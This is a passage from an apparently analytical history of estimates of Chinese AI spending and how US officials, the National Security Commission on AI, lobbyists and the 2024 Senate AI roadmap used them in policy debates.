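In February 2020, two months after the CSET paper, Colvin and colleagues published a far smaller figure of $138 million for 2018. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the American government, and they asked the narrower question of which Chinese expenditures could fairly be compared with US federal spending on civilian AI research. To qualify, the money had to come from the central government, go to AI, pay for R&D, and be likely to arrive. The $138 million met these conditions at least in part.

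Of this, $32 million came from the National Natural Science Foundation and $24 million from the National Key R&D Programs, out of more than $3 billion examined in each. The other $82 million came from a large national project on AI. They excluded guidance funds, though they estimated that the funds invested no more than $6 billion in 2018, a limit similar to Acharya and Arnold's.

The two teams had looked at much the same programs. For those programs alone, Acharya and Arnold's method gave $211 million to $452 million. Most of the difference between the teams' estimates came from how they defined AI. Colvin and colleagues used the definition that American agencies apply to their own budgets, under which a project counts as AI only if it does not belong mainly to another category, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. That reduced AI's share of the Key Programs to 0.7 percent, compared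 with Acharya and Arnold's 3 to 13 percent.

The choice of definition greatly affects estimates of a whole country's AI research spending. With AI's share set at 0.7 percent of applied research and 1 percent of basic research, Acharya and Arnold's method would put Chinese civilian AI R&D at about $0.5 billion, instead of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

Colvin and colleagues would have objected to that calculation. The foundation and the Key Programs accounted for only about 10 percent of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian R&D in 2018, and they are among the most open parts of it. The team doubted that anyone could analyze the other 90 percent as closely. They had also picked programs they already knew supported AI, so the shares they found might not hold elsewhere. They concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the national total or compare it with the American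 one.

The $138 million is therefore a lower bound on one part of Chinese spending. American agencies, using the same definition, planned to spend $654 million on AI research in fiscal 2020, plus $319 million on AI within other categories. Comparing the $138 million with the $654 million would put the United States ahead by almost five to one, but it would repeat Wood and Bowman's mistake in the opposite direction.

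The team's main example of a misleading comparison was the Tianjin fund. According to CSET, which carried a summary of the study on its website, Gregory Allen had made a similar comparison with Shanghai. Allen compared a Shanghai program of "$15 billion over 10 years" with $2 billion over five years from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and warned that a Chinese provincial government might outspend the American federal government. Allen did give the number of years, but DARPA was only one of many federal funders, and Shanghai's AI fund had started work in August 2019 with a tenth of the $15 billion it was seeking, as Acharya and Arnold noted.

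The summary blamed the Chinese government for deliberately hiding the numbers. That may be part of the explanation, particularly for military research. It can't be all of it, because the Pentagon's AI budget was also impossible to determine, and nobody accused the Pentagon of trying to mislead American analysts.

### The military contracts of 2020

Neither team could say much about the Chinese military, the part of the question that mattered most to Jamieson. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) studied the military's purchases. They collected more than 66,000 notices that the Chinese military and state-owned defense companies had published between April and November 2020, of which 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts. They searched these for words such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", found 523 contracts, and removed 180 that had nothing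 to do with AI. The remaining 343 were 1.9 percent of the equipment contracts.

To convert this into dollars, Fedasiuk and colleagues took China's official 2021 defense budget of $209 billion and assumed that 41 percent went to equipment, as in 2017. That gave $86 billion for equipment, 1.9 percent of which is $1.6 billion. They called this a floor, because the most expensive AI projects were probably secret and because research spending would not appear among equipment purchases.

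There are good reasons to expect a higher number, but $1.6 billion is not a strict minimum, because the calculation uses AI's share of the number of contracts as its share of the money. Only 205 of the AI contracts listed a price. These averaged $240,000 and totaled about $50 million, and the largest was for $3 million. If contracts for the military's other equipment, which includes ships and aircraft, are larger on average than those for AI software, AI's share of the money is below 1.9 percent.

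They took their ceiling of $2.7 billion from Acharya and Arnold, who had given it as the most China could have spent on military AI research in 2018. The $1.6 billion was an estimate of purchases. A military can spend money on both research and purchases, so the two numbers are not the low and high ends of one range.

Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that Chinese military spending on AI was in the low billions of dollars and "likely on par with that of the U.S. military". They cited estimates that the Pentagon had spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, which would put China ahead. In the same passage, they gave a further $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for American spending on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese count already included such systems, and 121 of its 343 contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Including them in the American count raises it to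 between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion, which would probably put the United States ahead. The American figures have problems too, as the dispute over the 2020 budget had shown. The estimates could reasonably be read as showing rough parity or a lead for either country.

Reporters tended to give the interpretation that was worse for the United States. The South China Morning Post reported that the Chinese military could be spending as much as the American military or even more, though it also mentioned the unmanned systems. The Record's *China’s PLA has made ‘extraordinary progress’ in procuring AI for combat* said the two were spending about the same.

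The more practical finding for policy was that American export controls and sanctions named only 8 percent of the 273 companies that supplied the AI equipment. Some suppliers were in the business of reselling foreign components. That was evidence for tighter controls on chips and other technology. On weapons safety, some Chinese officers had expressed serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, but laboratories linked to the military were working on automatic target recognition that such weapons could use.

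### Whether the figure or its correction changed anything

MIT Technology Review wrote that the $70 billion figure "floats around Washington" and had helped feed a fear that the United States was losing an AI arms race. That is a credible description of the mood, but it is harder to connect the figure to a decision.

The Pentagon announced its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office that would spread AI through the armed forces, before Jamieson spoke. The executive order of February 2019 came seven months after the speech but contained no figure for Chinese spending. The South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* reported a different source of concern, a memo in which Defense Secretary James Mattis had suggested to Trump a national AI strategy to keep pace with China.

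The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2020 is a better candidate for a decision influenced by the $70 billion estimate. It was the first request after the speech, and by Bloomberg's count it raised AI research funding from about $1.4 billion to $4 billion in a single year. But no known budget document or vote cites the estimate. The growth had also begun earlier, since Bloomberg's $4 billion was seven times the level of four years before, so officials who wanted more money for military AI had already been getting it without Jamieson's estimate.

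The correction seems to have had some effect on later research. Fedasiuk and colleagues adopted Acharya and Arnold's upper limit and did not mention the $70 billion when discussing China's spending. The emphasis could change even within Jamieson's service. In *China in Search of AI Supremacy*, written for an Air Force journal, Air National Guard captain Fuller used CSET's figures on private investment, which showed American companies attracting 64 percent of the world total in 2019. Fuller concluded that China "has not attracted the investment that most think", but still warned that it might one day take the lead.

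No prominent text published after 2019 is known to rely on the $70 billion estimate. This is weak evidence that the correction worked, because the estimate was a forecast for 2020 and would have gone out of date anyway.

Calls for more American spending continued despite the lower estimate. On December 17, 2019, the same month that Acharya and Arnold published their estimate, CNAS (2019) called for the federal government to raise its AI R&D spending to $25 billion a year by 2025. That was about three times Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate of the Chinese government's spending. CNAS called the sum "realistic and doable" because it was less than 19 percent of federal R&D spending. Anyone who supported more funding because of what the research would achieve had no need to change position when the Chinese figure fell.

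People cited Jamieson's figure to argue for military budgets and faster adoption, and there is no sign that anyone cited it against a particular safety rule. It could still have affected safety indirectly. According to MIT Technology Review, experts had warned that the arms-race mood could lead the United States to neglect basic research and restrict the international collaborations behind much of the progress in AI. Governments that believe they are racing each other may also find it harder to agree on limits to military AI. But the mood had many sources. The month before the correction, a government commission on AI and national security led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had declared that China was investing more in AI than the United States.

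## The National Security Commission on AI and the $1.4 trillion infrastructure plan, 2019 to 2022

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a defense bill in 2018. In November 2019, the commission declared that China was investing more in AI than the United States, and it later recommended that the federal government multiply its civilian AI research budget by 32. While the commission was working, a much larger figure for Chinese spending, $1.4 trillion, appeared in the press. A lobbying group later cited that figure in its campaign against AI regulation.

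### The commission and its members

According to NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the commission's mandate was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defense. Congress had therefore asked it how to speed up AI, so the commission would probably have recommended acceleration however much China spent.

The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners. Eric Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The 15 commissioners listed in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* include Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore of Google.

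All four companies sold cloud computing, and the commission told the government that it "must become a better customer" of private AI firms. This was a plain conflict of interest, but it doesn't explain everything the commission proposed. Much of the research money would have gone to universities, and the commission complained that companies were hiring away their professors.

### A comparison without an amount

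NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) describes China in its introduction as "organized, resourced, and determined to win the technology competition". It argues that even large technology companies cannot be expected to compete with "the resources of China". The introduction gives no figure for those resources. It warns that China could become the world's AI superpower within a decade, citing an index of countries that the British news company Tortoise Media published in December 2019.

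The claim about companies needed a dollar figure because the available estimates suggested the opposite. CSET had estimated Chinese public spending on AI R&D at no more than $8.4 billion in 2018, and its figures on private investment showed American companies well ahead.

The commission could easily have known of the lower estimate. Jason Matheny, a commissioner, also directed CSET, and the draft's opening pages cite three other CSET papers, one from the same month as the estimate. They also cite Gregory Allen's "tens of billions" paper, but for a point about Chinese companies' ties to the security services. The introduction does not repeat or correct the claim that China was investing more.

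Matheny may have had no objection to the recommendations themselves. He co-wrote a report that called accounts of China's advantages in AI "greatly exaggerated" but still recommended that the United States invest more in basic research, according to an article republished by CSET.

### The $32 billion goal

The commission approved its final report on March 1, 2021. The best-known recommendation, in NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, is for Congress to double federal spending on non-defense AI R&D every year, from $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion by fiscal 2026.

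The arithmetic is off by a year. Doubling $1 billion annually from fiscal 2020 gives $32 billion in fiscal 2025 and $64 billion in fiscal 2026. The total is $32 billion in fiscal 2026 only if the doubling starts from $1 billion in fiscal 2021, a year for which the Trump administration had already requested $1.5 billion.

The commission justified the increase by pointing to conditions in the United States. Professors and graduate students were leaving for industry, the supply of trained people was not keeping up with demand, and technical and ethical standards lagged behind the technology. It did not present the $32 billion as a match for a Chinese budget. Acharya and Arnold's upper estimate for Chinese spending on civilian AI research in 2018 was only $5.7 billion. That spending would have had to grow by 24 percent a year to reach $32 billion in 2026.

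Part of the money was to go through a new National Technology Foundation, whose budget for all the technologies it covered would eventually reach $20 billion a year. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year on AI R&D by 2025, the American Institute of Physics reported. The civilian and military goals add up to $40 billion, the sum the commission called a "modest down payment for future breakthroughs", according to VentureBeat.

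### Testing

The commission listed eleven areas of research that might not attract enough private money. Several concerned safety, including how to test and verify AI systems, make them withstand attacks, and assess their risks. Others would make the systems more capable, including work on autonomy and on "more general AI". The commission did not divide the $32 billion among the eleven areas, so nobody can tell how much would have paid for safety research. It also misjudged private interest in more general AI, on which companies have since spent far more than $32 billion a year.

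The draft's advice on military and intelligence systems was to "be quick, but don't hurry". It described some current AI as "narrow and brittle" and called for rigorous testing of all of it. But it argued that delay was dangerous, because American troops might one day have only outdated tools against a modern enemy. These proposals would have improved testing methods and the government's use of them, but would not have required private companies to test products before selling them.

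### The case against a weapons treaty

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* advised the United States to keep opposing a global ban on autonomous weapons, which was the commission's clearest position against a safety measure. The commission believed that a properly tested weapon, used on a human commander's authority, could comply with the laws of war and might spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately. The commission also gave three reasons against a treaty.

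Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and a broad one could restrict systems the United States already used. China had shown the difficulty of defining them in 2018, when it supported a ban with a very narrow definition.

Compliance would also be impossible to verify. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its software, so foreign inspectors would need access to the code at short notice, and no military was likely to allow that.

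Finally, commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". A treaty would then mainly constrain countries that obey international law. If American allies signed and the United States did not, American and allied forces might also find it harder to fight together.

The commission's argument does not depend on Chinese spending, and the commission could have made the same case even if it had believed that China spent a tenth as much as the United States.

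The Next Web (2021) reported that critics immediately disputed the position. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's confidence with the view of human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to follow the laws of war. Human Rights Watch had argued this some years earlier in a report that answered 16 arguments against a ban and maintained that a ban was feasible.

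The commission's own warnings gave its critics some of their best arguments. Just Security highlighted its concern that conflicts could escalate by accident, because AI systems could fail or interact in unforeseen ways in combat and faster fighting would leave less time to calm a crisis. The commission also doubted that Russia and China tested their weapons as carefully as the United States did, which supporters of a treaty would see as a reason to seek common rules.

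The commission's argument about verification was inconsistent too. The same chapter urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. The commission conceded that nobody could verify such promises but thought they "could still be stabilizing". If an unverifiable promise can be worth having, the lack of verification isn't enough reason to reject a weapons treaty. The commission could fairly reply that the nuclear declaration restated existing American policy and the United States would lose nothing by it if others cheated, while a ban would mean giving up weapons. But that reply depends on the third reason, China's and Russia's bad faith.

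The evidence of bad faith was mixed, at least for China. Chinese participants in unofficial talks had been reluctant to say that their government would make the nuclear promise, but NSCAI saw growing signs that China wanted formal talks on military AI, and recommended pursuing them. It also recommended research into ways of verifying future agreements, and left open regulating particular types of weapon once verification was possible.

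### What became law

Congress had included several of the commission's earlier recommendations in its latest defense bill before the final report came out, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress*. That bill contained the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which created a White House office to coordinate AI research, gave a network of research institutes a legal basis and authorized more money for AI at four agencies, though Congress still had to appropriate it. The same act also directed NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023.

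The commission had some success with semiconductors. It asked for at least $15 billion in subsidies for American chip factories and a 40 percent tax credit, according to Lincoln Network, a policy group. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a 25 percent credit.

The $32 billion remained a recommendation. SCSP (2024), a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, complained that federal spending was far below the goal. A group of senators revived the goal that year. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts non-defense AI R&D at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had recommended by then. Alarm about Chinese spending may have helped the commission's case, but not enough to secure the funding.

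The United States already opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, so the commission's advice against one did not change policy. Its proposal on nuclear weapons had more success. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The $1.4 trillion for "new infrastructure"

In the spring of 2020, the Chinese government was promoting "new infrastructure" to help the economy recover from the pandemic. WRI's *4 Investment Areas to Stimulate China's Economy After COVID-19* traces the idea to a 2018 government conference. New infrastructure covered seven areas: 5G mobile networks, data centers, AI, internet-connected industry, charging stations for electric vehicles, long-distance power lines and intercity rail. *Will "New Infrastructure" Jumpstart China’s Economy?* points out that the last three are traditional infrastructure.

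On May 14, the business news service Yicai Global reported that CCID, a government-backed think tank, expected Chinese regions to spend 10 trillion yuan, or $1.4 trillion, on this infrastructure by 2025. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *China Has a New $1.4 Trillion Plan to Overtake U.S. in Tech* (2020) brought the figure to a much larger audience. It described a "masterplan" under which China "will invest an estimated $1.4 trillion over six years", with city governments and private companies such as Huawei doing the building. The amount and end date match CCID's forecast, so that forecast is the likely source.

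The $1.4 trillion figure was a forecast, though the word "plan" made it sound like a budget. *China bets on 'new infrastructure'*, from the German research institute MERICS, attributes the figure to analysts at a think tank and a securities firm, who expected investment of 10 trillion to 17.5 trillion yuan over the six years. MERICS did not doubt that the government was serious about the program itself.

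AI probably accounted for a small part of the $1.4 trillion. IDC and Inspur put China's whole AI market in 2020 at $6.27 billion, while the plan averaged $233 billion a year over six years. If the AI market had grown by 25 percent a year, it would have totaled about $71 billion over six years, or 5 percent of the plan. Some of the data center spending would also have served AI, which could raise the share. But no plausible growth in the AI market would account for $1.4 trillion, so most of the money must have been for other things.

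Not all of the money was public, either. BOFIT (2020) reports a ministry estimate of about 1.2 trillion yuan for building the 5G network between 2020 and 2025, or 12 percent of CCID's total. The telecom carriers would pay for much of this. According to TechNode (2020), the three big carriers had budgeted 180.3 billion yuan for 5G in 2020 alone. The Chinese state controls all three, but they earn their money from customers. Adding their budgets to those of city governments and private companies gives a total for infrastructure investment, which does not show how much the government spent.

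Much of the investment may also have been planned already. WRI found that 25 provinces had announced plans worth 49.6 trillion yuan, about $7 trillion. Many of the projects came from the existing five-year plan, and only a small portion of the money was for new infrastructure.

### From antitrust to AI regulation

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group founded in December 2019, made the best-documented use of the $1.4 trillion figure. The Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of large technology companies, reports in *Working the Refs* that a Facebook spokesperson confirmed in May 2020 that the company was contributing to American Edge. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* puts contributions from Facebook, now Meta, at $38 million for the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. American Edge received another $47.5 million in 2021-22 from a donor it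 did not name.

American Edge first campaigned against antitrust legislation. In June 2021 a House committee approved six antitrust bills, four of them aimed at the largest internet platforms. In a television advertisement that August, "Who Will Lead?", the group warned that "these overreaching bills will strengthen our adversaries" and showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Kelly (2022), an article by the group's chief executive, told lawmakers to encourage investment instead of trying to "punish large technology companies". The Hill's *Ex-national security officials warn against antitrust bills in new ad campaign* reported that former security officials made a similar case in the group's later advertisements.

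These messages presented China as a general threat. No known advertisement from the antitrust campaign cited the $1.4 trillion figure, so a link between the figure and those bills cannot be documented.

The link between the commission and the campaign is easier to document. American Edge Project's *2023 Toolkit* (2023), written for new members of Congress, quotes the commission's warning that China has the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI. American Edge used the warning to oppose "anti-innovation legislation", whereas the commission had used it to argue that the government "must take a hands-on approach" to competition in technology.

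In 2024 the group turned to AI. Between February and June it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements against AI regulation, which 6 million to 7.5 million people saw, by Transformer's count. One advertisement called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". When Transformer asked about the campaign, Kelly replied that the group was running it because China "has a $1.4 trillion dollar plan to supplant the United States" as technology leader. The template letter American Edge offered to supporters mentioned Chinese patents, so the group may have used the $1.4 trillion figure more to explain the campaign than in the advertisements themselves.

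Two of the group's advisers, the former senators Kent Conrad and Saxby Chambliss, used the figure in an argument about AI rules. In *A playbook for winning the tech race against China*, published in the Washington Examiner, they object to proposals to "restrict open-source models or establish stringent oversight bodies". They write that China "has taken a different approach" and is "investing more than $1.4 trillion to become the global tech leader". Meta, the group's known funder, publishes open-source models, so restrictions on them would have hurt the company.

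Unlike the $150 billion and $70 billion figures, this one was clearly used to argue against safety policy. The argument is poor because a forecast that included railways and charging stations is very weak evidence about whether an AI oversight body would put American developers behind. China was also not an example of investment without rules, since its 2017 plan had promised AI laws and safety testing.

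The figure had doubled by 2025, when *Race For The Future*, a paper from the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, claimed that China was investing "more than $2.8 trillion". The paper says that half came from "state-driven funds" for AI, chips and other strategic technologies between 2020 and 2025, and that another $1.4 trillion will go into Chinese AI by 2030. The first half has the same amount and dates as CCID's forecast, but omits the railways and private companies. The second may come from the 2017 plan's target of 10 trillion yuan for industries related to AI, worth about $1.4 trillion at recent exchange rates. If so, the paper added a forecast of infrastructure investment to a sales target and described the total as investment.

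The paper recommends "light-touch" regulation and warns against expansive antitrust laws. American Edge gave the Lexington Institute $25,000 in 2020 and paid for a white paper that year, but there is no evidence that it paid for this one.

The four platform bills expired in January 2023 without a vote of the full House. The companies had lobbied against them directly, and from the start the campaign had included a security argument that omitted the $1.4 trillion. The effect of such arguments on AI regulation is even harder to test, because the 2024 advertisements did not name the legislation they opposed.

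## The $50 billion comparison behind the Senate's AI roadmap, 2024

On May 15, 2024, four senators published a roadmap for AI policy. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, led the group, which also included the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They asked Congress for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI and left most questions of regulation to the Senate's committees. Schumer justified the money by saying that if China invested $50 billion and America invested "in nothing", China would inevitably get ahead, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld.

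Schumer did not say where the number came from, who in China would invest the money, or over how many years.

### Schumer's earlier comparisons

Schumer had been comparing Chinese and American spending since at least November 2019, when he was minority leader. At a conference organized by the National Security Commission on AI, he announced that a draft bill to put $100 billion into AI research over five years was circulating in Congress. The bill would also create an agency for emerging technology under the National Science Foundation. He said China was already outspending the United States "three, four, five to one", according to Axios' *A $100 billion proposal to boost U.S. AI funding*. Axios noted that totals for Chinese government spending were hard to come by. It cited Shanghai's plan to invest $15 billion over ten years, which was a fund's target, and the roughly $1 billion a year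 of U.S. federal money for non-defense AI.

Schumer's ratio had some basis. Acharya and Arnold's estimate, published the next month, implies that China spent about two to six times the American $1 billion on civilian AI research. But the ratio holds only for civilian research and a broad definition of AI, and Schumer specified neither.

In 2020 Schumer and Young introduced a version of the proposal as the Endless Frontier Act, which covered ten fields of technology, including AI. Parts of it became law in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the proposed agency became a directorate of the National Science Foundation. The law authorized far more money for research than Congress later appropriated. Schumer still regarded the law as a success, and in Washington AI Network's *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview with Tammy Haddad* (2024) he called it his model for AI.

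Work on the roadmap began in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That fall the four senators held nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 experts from companies, universities and civil society, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). Schumer said that everyone raised a hand when he asked the technology executives, advocates and skeptics at the first forum whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI.

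The $32 billion, the commission's old goal for civilian AI research, came up at the second forum, in October. Nearly everyone there agreed that it was "a floor, not a ceiling", Schumer reported in *Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*. He gave competition with China as one reason to spend the money but did not say how much China was spending. The commission clearly influenced the senators. Its former chair, Eric Schmidt, was one of only two people they invited to more than one forum, according to Miller and colleagues.

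The ninth forum, on December 6, 2023, covered national security and followed a forum on "doomsday scenarios" earlier that day. Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks* that there was "no doubt" that the United States led the world in AI. He called China the only other country "investing in AI like the U.S." and said that its government had made "significant investments" since 2017, again without giving an amount. At a press conference afterward, he asked for "robust investments" to keep the American lead, FedScoop's *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge* reported.

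On May 8, 2024, a week before the roadmap came out, Schumer said that China was "spending much more money right now" on science and AI than the United States. He was speaking in the Washington AI Network interview, at an event run by Schmidt's think tank. In a little over five months, he had gone from saying that China invested like the United States to saying that it invested much more, and then to comparing $50 billion with nothing. He cited no new estimate that would explain the change.

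### Where the $50 billion may have come from

The $50 billion figure has no known public source. The simplest explanation is that Schumer made up a round number to illustrate a point. His sentence began with "if", and he cannot have meant its second half literally, since he knew the government was already paying for AI research.

The $50 billion figure may instead have come from a ratio that Rounds used the same day, when he said, "China now spends probably about 10 times more than we do on AI ..." Federal spending on AI was about $4.9 billion in 2023, according to a count Stanford HAI published later, and ten times that is $49 billion. The match may be a coincidence, and Rounds gave no source for the ratio either.

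A third candidate is the Big Fund, China's national semiconductor fund. Its third phase had 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion) in capital, but it was registered only on May 24, nine days after Schumer spoke. Reuters had reported in September 2023 that the fund was seeking about $40 billion, so he could have heard a later, higher figure in private. The fund would be a poor measure of AI spending because its money was for the whole chip industry and was to be invested over many years.

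Schumer may also have been thinking of an American program, the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52.7 billion for semiconductors and which he had just described as his model. The $184 billion estimate for Chinese guidance funds cannot be the source, because Beraja and colleagues' paper is dated July 2024, after he spoke.

### What the roadmap asked for

The four senators in the Senate AI Working Group wanted federal spending on non-defense AI to reach $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". Their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed emergency appropriations, which would avoid the spending caps then in force. Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* quoted Schumer as saying the money would "cement America's dominance in AI" and help in "outcompeting China".

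The American figure also caused some confusion. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, reported it as $32 billion over three years, which would make the yearly amount about a third of the roadmap's. Schumer's speech on the Senate floor didn't settle the matter, since he called it "a $32 billion surge" without giving a period.

*Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that Schumer also wanted a defense program "probably about as large". Together the two programs would have cost about $64 billion a year, more than the $50 billion he had attributed to China.

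Some of the civilian money would have gone to safety. The senators wanted to fund the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, and AI testing equipment at its parent agency, NIST. They also proposed that the Energy Department develop tests of whether AI models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But the $32 billion was also meant to cover science education, repairs to NIST's buildings, and a laboratory for new materials. The senators did not divide the total among these purposes, so the share for safety is unknown.

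On regulation, the roadmap mostly asks committees to "consider" or "explore" possible laws. The senators said existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI, and committees should look for gaps. If necessary, Congress could then require testing or transparency for particular high-risk uses. The senators also asked committees to consider whether developers needed clearer liability for harm, and to make sure any transparency rules "do not inhibit innovation". They supported one major law outright, a data privacy law.

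The senators were just as tentative about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of what people can. They asked committees to agree on a definition, assess how likely and how dangerous AGI was, and then develop a policy. Two other proposals could have led to strict controls. One was a framework for deciding when to restrict exports of powerful AI systems. The other was a test for when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with information on nuclear weapons design.

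### The objection and the senators' reply

Brookings' *What to make of the new AI Roadmap* (2024) summarized critics' view that the roadmap favored industry and offered too little protection against harm. "It's not enough to focus on investment and innovation," said Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" and contrasted the plan with European law. The Hill called the roadmap "light on calls for specific regulations".

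The senators replied that they had balanced the two aims. On the day of the release, Schumer argued in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that the country needed both "transformational innovation", such as cures for cancer, and "sustainable innovation", meaning guardrails against harms such as bias and lost jobs. Labor and civil rights leaders had taken part in the forums alongside executives. He also said that writing laws was the committees' job, and that finished bills would not have to wait for the rest.

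This answers the charge that the senators ignored the risks, but it does not explain why they treated money and rules so differently. Their spending proposal included an amount and an emergency procedure, while most of their regulatory proposals set no standard or deadline. Four senators can agree on a budget more easily than on a liability law, and the Senate normally leaves details to committees. Doing so was also risky in an election year with a divided Congress, because any bill that needed months of drafting was likely to run out of time.

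Schumer did not use the $50 billion figure to argue against a safety rule. A week earlier, he had said that guardrails "cannot stand in the way of innovation", but in the same interview he also defended them on competitive grounds, saying that without rules, companies that cut corners could gain an advantage over those that did not. Despite alarm about China, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI the week the roadmap came out.

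### Testing both halves of the comparison

Schumer's "nothing" was wrong even for federal spending alone. Stanford HAI's count of federal grants, contracts and similar agreements for AI implies $4.9 billion in 2023 and $5.9 billion in 2024. About four fifths of the 2024 grant money came from the health department and the National Science Foundation. A narrower official count, reported by Ambrose, put non-defense AI R&D at about $3 billion in fiscal 2023, including $1.8 billion for work with AI as its core focus. Schumer may have meant that America would invest nothing new, which would have been a fairer warning.

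Stanford HAI's 2024 index put private investment in American AI companies at $67.2 billion in 2023, compared with $7.8 billion in China. The growth rates in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition imply about $110 billion and $9.4 billion for 2024. The 2024 ratio is almost twelve to one in America's favor, roughly the reverse of the ratio Rounds gave.

China's government funds narrow this gap somewhat. Beraja and colleagues attribute $184 billion of investment to them from 2000 to 2023, spread across 9,623 AI firms and more than 20,000 investments, or about $19 million per firm. The average of $7.7 billion a year understates recent investment because most of the funds did not exist before 2013. If the funds had invested all the money in the last ten years of that period, the average would be about $18 billion a year. Investment in AI firms was growing from 2015, so the total for a single late year could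 have been higher still.

The total reflects the size of the funds more than a preference for AI. AI firms received 23 percent of the government funds' money and 21 percent of private venture capital, under the same broad definition of an AI firm. Firms with government backing increased their software output faster than those with private backing, but they started from a lower level and produced less in total. SCCEI concludes in its summary that it remains unclear whether the innovation justified the expense.

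Company capital expenditure was rising quickly in both countries. The table shows figures from the financial reports of Alibaba and Tencent in China and Alphabet and Meta in the United States. Alibaba's fiscal year runs from April to March, so its figures cover periods one quarter later than the others.

| Billion dollars | China 2023 | China 2024 | U.S. 2023 | U.S. 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI R&D (China) or federal AI awards (U.S.) | up to 10 | up to 10 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
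| Guidance fund investment in AI firms | 8 to 18 | 8 to 18 | none | none |
| Private investment | 7.8 | 9.4 | 67 | 110 |
| Capital expenditure, two companies | 8 | 23 | 60 | 92 |

The first two Chinese rows are rough estimates. The $10 billion is an upper limit for 2018, and public research spending has grown since. The guidance fund range is an average over past years, extended to 2024. The last row includes spending that was not for AI and omits other large companies, such as ByteDance in China and Microsoft and Amazon in the United States.

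The highest Chinese figures add up to about $44 billion for 2023 and $60 billion for 2024. These sums may count some money twice, but they suggest that $50 billion a year is a conceivable total for what Chinese governments, investors and large companies were putting into AI. The equivalent American sums are about $132 billion and $208 billion. Schumer's figure for China was therefore reasonable if it covered all these sources, but he was wrong to compare it with zero for the United States.

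Schumer did not say what period the $50 billion covered. If he meant annual spending by the Chinese government alone, the figure was probably too high. Doubling the 2018 limit on public R&D to allow for growth gives $20 billion. Adding $18 billion from guidance funds and the $5.6 billion that Beraja and colleagues give for government purchases of AI brings the total to about $44 billion. Each of these figures is generous, and some of the guidance funds' money comes from outside investors. But if he meant $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, he understated China's spending by a wide margin.

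### What Congress did

Congress never passed the emergency funding. Non-defense AI R&D spending was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, by CSIS's count, up from about $3 billion two years earlier. That increase closed about one percent of the gap to the $32 billion goal.

The safety proposals did little better. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to make the AI Safety Institute permanent in law, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The same month, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had included reporting requirements for advanced models, as Stanford HAI notes. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest models, in September 2024.

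One law did match a suggestion in the roadmap. The senators had supported considering legislation against distributing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It made publishing such images a crime and required online platforms to remove them on request, but it did not require anyone to test an AI system before release.

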